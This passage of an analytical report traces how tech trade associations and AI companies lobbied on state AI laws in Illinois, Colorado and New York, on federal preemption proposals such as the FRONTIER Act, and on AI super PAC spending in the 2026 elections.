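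TechNet said it objected because of the lack of standards, but did not explain why it set aside the view of two of its members, OpenAI and Anthropic. The simplest of a few likely explanations, all of them inferences, is that members have different interests. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish safety frameworks, so a law that makes every large competitor publish one and submit to an audit is a relatively small burden for them. Google and Meta would probably face the audit too, and as far as the reporting shows, neither joined them in testifying for the bill.

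Most of TechNet's members would never need an audit under SB 315, but they may fear the precedent, with some reason. In the same month, a researcher from the Data & Society Research Institute asked Colorado legislators to require annual audits of automated decision systems, which many ordinary companies use in hiring or lending. An association that accepted mandatory audits for frontier developers would find it harder to oppose audits of these systems.

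TechNet's internal rules may also have mattered, though it does not publish how its members endorse a position. If it needs broad agreement, two members could not have made it support the bill, but they might have kept it from opposing the bill outright. Its criticism of a single clause is consistent with such a compromise, but also with TechNet simply disliking only the audit.

A more cynical reading is that a company can take credit for supporting a bill while its association works to weaken it. This reading fits Anthropic poorly, since it had helped amend the bill and had supported SB 53 the year before despite TechNet's objections. There is too little evidence to tell whether it fits OpenAI.

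The other associations deliberately keep some distance from their funders. Bos added a footnote to both of her Illinois documents saying that NetChoice's views are not necessarily those of its members. Chamber of Progress says its partners, which according to WIRED also include Apple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, have no vote. A letter from either group therefore doesn't necessarily state what Google or Amazon wants.

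### Colorado

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, addressed discrimination by AI systems that were a substantial factor in "consequential decisions" about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or medical care. It put duties on both developers and deployers, the businesses that use the systems, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Deployers had to take reasonable care, which they could demonstrate with a risk management programme, and had to write impact assessments of a system's likely risks. Hospitals, banks and insurers therefore had as much at stake as technology companies.

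The technology associations started from different positions. Chamber of Progress (2024) urged senators on April 15 to oppose the bill and asked Polis on May 10 to veto it. It wanted the state to strengthen its existing laws on civil rights, housing and equal pay, which apply whether or not a computer made the decision. TechNet was less hostile. Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB24-205* (2024), the official record of a House hearing on May 4, records TechNet's Ruthie Barko testifying "to amend" the bill, while the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce and the state AFL-CIO, a union federation, testified against it.

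BSA went furthest in accepting the bill's duties. In a letter for a Senate hearing on April 24, BSA (2024) commended impact assessments as an accountability tool and welcomed the risk management provisions. It still wanted a narrower definition of consequential decisions, the removal of a section on general-purpose models, and no obligation to report discrimination to the attorney general. When the bill passed, a BSA representative said it "rightly focuses on high-risk uses of AI", according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2024). The US Chamber of Commerce was asking for a veto at the time.

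The bill suited BSA's members because it divided responsibility between the seller and the user of a system, much as BSA had recommended in California. The software company Workday, which BSA's letter lists as a member, may have a more direct connection to the bill. In testimony for the same hearing as the letter, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said that key parts of the bill matched Workday's model legislation almost word for word.

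Polis signed the bill with a statement of his reservations. On May 24, 16 organisations thanked him for those reservations in AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024). The signatories included TechNet, CCIA, Chamber of Progress and groups for payment companies, lenders, advertisers and hospitals, but not BSA or NetChoice. Because the bill was already law, Chamber of Progress and TechNet could both ask for a task force and changes before it took effect.

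Their requests diverged again once the task force met. TechNet (2024) asked for narrower definitions, a delay, the removal of consumers' right to appeal, and a "right to cure", meaning a chance to fix a violation before the state can penalise it. In December, *Proposals to Improve SB24-205* (Champoux, 2024) presented a joint list for TechNet, the Colorado Technology Association and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. The list left the requirement for risk management programmes in place but asked that a company be able to satisfy it by following a widely recognised framework. TechNet, too, could therefore accept part of what BSA had praised.

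In *Implementation and potential modification of SB 24-205* (2025), Chamber of Progress called for a different kind of law, with rules set sector by sector, or at least a delay. The letter is dated December 2025 but was probably written in December 2024. CCIA also favoured more time, and when legislators postponed the law to the end of June 2026, it wrote to Polis in support (CCIA, 2025).

The replacement came out of a private working group Polis convened after the public task force failed to agree. The Sum & Substance's *Once-controversial AI regulatory bill gets unanimous backing in first committee* (2026) reported that union, consumer and business members all approved the group's proposal in March 2026, and that most of it became SB 26-189. Polis signed the bill on May 14. The new law drops the impact assessments, the risk management programmes and the explicit duty of care. Instead, deployers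 must tell people when an automated system helps make an important decision about them and, if the decision goes against them, explain the system's role.

TechNet got several things it had asked for in 2024, including a 60-day right to cure, an end to self-reporting and a start date in 2027. Other changes were less favorable to business. Goodwin notes that the new law probably covers more decisions than the old one, removes exemptions for banks, and stops developers and deployers from using contracts to shift liability for discrimination to each other. They share that liability under existing anti-discrimination law, which is close to what Chamber of Progress had recommended to Polis two years earlier. The new law also dropped the assessments that BSA had praised, though it is unclear whether BSA tried to save them.

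### Missing signatures

| Group | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois | SB 24-205, Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | No known position | Criticised the audit in committee | Sought amendments, then signed the May 24 letter |
| Chamber of Progress | Joint letter | Own letter, against | Asked for a veto, then signed the May 24 letter |
| CCIA | Joint letter and own veto request | Own veto request | Signed the May 24 letter |
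| NetChoice | Joint letter and own veto request | Own testimony and veto request | Did not sign the May 24 letter |
| BSA | Joint letter | No known position | Praised some duties, sought amendments, did not sign the May 24 letter |

A missing signature is good evidence of disagreement only when the group has also written something different. BSA's absence from the Colorado letter is fairly good evidence, because a month earlier BSA had praised duties that other groups disliked. NetChoice's absence from the same letter is not good evidence, since NetChoice may have had other priorities or not been invited.

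Official witness lists can also leave out groups that took part in the debate. At the first hearing on SB 26-189, on May 5, 2026, TechNet's Andrew Wood asked legislators to narrow what companies must disclose to consumers, The Sum & Substance reported. But the witness list in the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026) doesn't include him or TechNet. He may have made the request in writing, since the committee filed written testimony separately.

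TechNet's reason for not signing the New York letter is unclear. Anthropic and OpenAI may have objected to the letter, but OpenAI also belonged to BSA, which signed it. TechNet had no office in Albany and may have left the bill to local groups, or it may have lobbied Hochul's staff privately.

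## Federal preemption: public statements and election spending

The associations' most ambitious answer to state AI bills is federal preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. TechNet and CCIA have repeatedly argued that fifty different sets of rules would slow the whole industry, and TechNet adds that startups would suffer most because large companies can afford to comply. Their argument is stronger against laws like Colorado's, which apply to ordinary businesses, than against the frontier safety laws, which resemble one another and mostly don't apply to startups.

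The main objection to federal preemption is its timing. Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* reported a November 2025 television interview with Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. He wanted a federal standard eventually, but asked whether Congress should stop the states before it had solved the problem itself. If Congress blocked state laws and then failed to pass its own, there would be neither state nor federal rules. Supporters of a pause reply that it would give Congress time to write a national law. But it would also give companies less reason to accept one, since they would no longer face state laws in the meantime.

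### The moratorium and the executive order

In 2025, Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. In June, TechNet defended it as a "pause" on laws about AI development and wrote that states could still enforce laws on child safety, privacy and discrimination. It also claimed that Americans wanted the pause, citing its own poll with Morning Consult, in which 76 percent of voters supported a single national standard. The poll doesn't support that claim, because the moratorium contained no national standard and a voter could support a standard but oppose the moratorium.

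TechNet then applauded a compromise between Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the senators agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses. Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day, saying that Congress had shown it could not legislate on new technology. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

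The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations* is undated and doesn't name a bill, but it probably refers to the moratorium. It includes TechNet, NetChoice and SIIA, along with Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The list omits CCIA, BSA, Chamber of Progress, OpenAI and Anthropic, but this is weak evidence of their positions, because CCIA had publicly argued for preemption that May.

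By November 2025, members of Congress were considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill. TechNet no longer wrote of a pause and instead asked for a federal framework with "carefully crafted preemption provisions". It said that states could still regulate harmful uses of AI within their borders. Such a law would override SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which regulate developers, but might leave in place many rules on how employers or hospitals use AI. It would therefore benefit Google or Meta more than most of TechNet's members.

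The attempt ran into Republican opposition, including from Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, as CFO Dive reported. President Trump instead signed an executive order on December 11 that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. TechNet called the order "an important step" but said that Congress had to act too. It was right, because an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

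### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In return, frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, report accidents to a federal centre and submit to audits by outside bodies that the centre licensed.

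Linda Moore, TechNet's president, first said that the draft should help advance a "long-overdue conversation" in Congress, according to TechNet, and in July she called it "a constructive starting point". Patrick Hedger, NetChoice's policy director, was more critical, saying that the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

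The two associations may disagree less than this suggests. Both had criticised mandatory audits in Illinois only weeks earlier, and TechNet's statement on the draft did not mention audits. A federal licensing system would partly provide the standards that TechNet had found missing in Illinois. TechNet may also have been willing to accept audits in exchange for preemption, or wanted to stay on good terms with two legislators whose bill it hoped to change. Federal press statements are weaker evidence here than state letters because they rarely list the amendments a group wants.

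Most criticism from outside the industry was about preemption. The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). On June 16, more than 200 state legislators, almost evenly split between the parties, asked Congress to remove the preemption clause (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026). The Alliance for Secure AI Action, a safety group, liked the audits but still wanted states to take the lead.

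Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of duties:

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks when it deploys it, and must report critical safety incidents.
- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly compliance audit.
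- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a licensed outside body for ongoing assessment of whether their safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

"Acceptable" here means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a standard at least as subjective as anything TechNet objected to in Illinois.

Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning third-party audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, although the word "new" might seem to spare existing laws. States could still protect minors, regulate the businesses that use AI, and enforce laws that apply to everyone.

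TechNet welcomed the bill as part of "the continued evolution of the conversation", without endorsing it. It also did not repeat its objection to revenue thresholds, the first complaint in its joint letter on SB 53. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but its absence is weak evidence that it opposed the bill. In March its president, Matt Schruers, had welcomed the urgency of a White House proposal for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, but warned that overly restrictive rules might invite legal challenge.

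On November 19, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with floor preemption, a weaker form that leaves stricter state laws in force. Axios had predicted in June that a Democratic House would probably prefer its own party's framework to the bipartisan deal, so Trahan may have been trying to preserve her bill's chances.

This is much worse for the associations, because developers would be subject to federal audits and still have to follow any state law that went further. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast still listed as an open question whether CCIA would accept a federal floor.

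### CCIA's $600 billion estimate

CCIA tried to estimate the cost of state regulation while Congress was debating the defence bill. In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. He suggested that this could pay for a $2,500 cheque for every adult citizen.

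About $39 billion of the total would come from cheaper contracts. Wagener expected the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years and used 15 percent as the average productivity gain for workers who use AI. He assumed that uniform national rules would raise AI adoption by 20 percent. Twenty percent of 15 percent is 3 percent, and 3 percent of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion. He gave no evidence for the 20 percent, and his estimate also depends on contractors passing all their savings on to the government.

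The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue, and this part of the calculation has a much bigger problem, because it credits preemption with all the growth forecast from AI. Wagener started with a Penn Wharton Budget Model forecast that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. He spread the gain over the decade, which gives about $3.2 trillion in extra output, and multiplied that by 17.3 percent, federal revenue's usual share of GDP. Crediting the whole gain to preemption in effect assumes that AI would add nothing to GDP through 2035 if states kept their laws. Elsewhere in the same article, Wagener wrote only that adoption would "likely slow significantly". If preemption were responsible for a tenth of the gain, the extra revenue would be about $56 billion.

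Six months earlier, Wagener had put the savings at up to $269 billion in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025). His figure for contract savings was higher, at $65 billion, because he assumed a 25 percent productivity gain. His figure for tax revenue was much lower because he held the yearly gain in output at $120 billion instead of letting it grow. He attributed the whole gain to preemption in that version too.

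State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to Wagener's tally of data from the National Conference of State Legislatures. Most of the "more than 1,000" bills that TechNet described as a maze of conflicting requirements had therefore not become law.

### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million pledged. Fortune (2025) reported that it would back friendly candidates in both parties, at national and state level, and oppose those it saw as holding AI back. The main super PAC passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, the group's organisers modelled it on the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake network, and the two share a strategist.

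By March 31, 2026, four people had supplied about 99 percent of the money raised by the network's main super PAC, though the network describes itself as a broad industry effort. The super PAC had raised $75.5 million by that date, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, had given $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna had given $25 million between them.

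Leading the Future has also claimed more money than its filings show. It said it began 2026 with $70 million in hand, according to NOTUS, but the filings of the super PAC and its affiliates totaled $49.6 million (Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026)). In April it announced that the network had raised more than $140 million (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)). The difference may be pledges or money held by Build American AI.

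Build American AI is the network's advocacy arm, a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors. In November 2025 it announced a $10 million campaign for a national AI law, with television advertisements and a plan for 10,000 calls to congressional offices in one week. The campaign is much closer to a trade association's work than to a super PAC's, and the public knows less about who paid for it than it would for a super PAC's.

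The rival network, Public First, started a few months after Leading the Future. It wants stronger safeguards and also has a super PAC for each party. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the network's affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action, saying that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", as WYSU (2026) reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million.

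*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections, but a restricted gift can still free up other money for campaigns. Public First Action does not disclose its donors either. According to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the networks are not complete opposites even on preemption, and both support some safeguards.

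Meta set up its own super PACs in August and September 2025, one for California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for races in other states. Because state legislators vote on state AI bills, these committees bear on those bills more directly than a congressional campaign does. They are evidence of what Meta wants, but they don't show that the industry has a common plan.

### The Bores primary and the November results

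Leading the Future named Bores its first target for 2026. He was running in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. The two networks spent $50.7 million on all primaries, 42 percent of it on that race.

Published figures for spending on the race differ slightly. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports more than $8.1 million spent against Bores and about $15 million for him, roughly $23 million altogether. Sledge's combined figure is $21.3 million. Citation Needed's tracker lists $8.2 million against Bores, which would leave about $13.1 million of Sledge's total for him. The sources therefore agree on Leading the Future's spending against Bores but differ by nearly $2 million on Public First's spending for him. Stan may have included allied groups or later filings.

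On either count, Bores's supporters far outspent Leading the Future, and he still lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is hard to read as a vote against regulation. One critic pointed out in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Leading the Future did not publicly celebrate. The attack on Bores might still have frightened other state legislators. It did not stop Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose AI transparency bill the White House had opposed, from criticising AI super PAC money during his state Senate campaign, which he won.

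Leading the Future spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its largest expenditure in a competitive race supported Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to Annie Andrews. Stan reported $4.8 million in support for Graham, while Citation Needed's tracker shows $5.2 million. In North Carolina, the network spent $509,000 on Laurie Buckhout's Republican primary, and she lost in November (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*).

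Public First had mixed results. Manny Rutinel, a Democrat, unseated a Republican in Colorado after the network spent $600,000 against the incumbent, but Rhett Marques lost in Alabama after it had spent $960,000 on his primary. Most Republicans whom either side backed in close races lost. Democrats generally did well that night, so these defeats are weak evidence about AI. Wins in safe seats are also weak evidence, since those candidates would have won anyway.

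Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million, enough to matter in 2028. However, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Links between TechNet and Leading the Future

The clearest documented link between TechNet and the Leading the Future network is the venture fund SV Angel, a TechNet member. Its founder, Ron Conway, gave the network $500,000 in October 2025, less than 1 percent of what the network raised. OpenAI is also a TechNet member, but the donation from its president, Brockman, was personal and doesn't establish the company's position. OpenAI testified for Illinois's SB 315 while Brockman was funding a network that wanted to override such laws.

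Shared funders are weak evidence that TechNet is working with Leading the Future, because TechNet has members on both sides of the election spending. Anthropic pays dues to TechNet and also finances Public First, the main opponent of Leading the Future. If OpenAI's membership proved that TechNet was working with Leading the Future, Anthropic's would prove that it was working with Public First.

The timing is also weak evidence of coordination. TechNet's case for preemption, CCIA's estimate and Build American AI's campaign all date from around November 2025, when Congress was deciding whether to put preemption in the defence bill. Three groups with the same aim each had reason to speak up then. TechNet and Andreessen Horowitz both appear on the Senate Commerce Committee's list of supporters, but the list also includes the Meat Institute, which is from outside the tech industry. TechNet is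 not among the top donors listed by Citation Needed and Transformer, and no shared staff or joint campaign has come to light.

Campaign finance filings would probably not reveal any cooperation, because a super PAC does not have to report its conversations with a trade association. Leading the Future's ads also reveal little about its aims. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that before the Texas primary, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI.

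The filings do not fully show where the money went. Citation Needed's tracker puts the network's fundraising at $80.8 million and its direct spending on federal races at $37.3 million. About $20 million is left over, so some $23 million went elsewhere. Part of that paid for a PAC that supported Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and some presumably covered running costs. The network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarised Sledge's reporting. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. When a committee pays such a company, its filing may name the company without showing who did the work or ultimately received the money.
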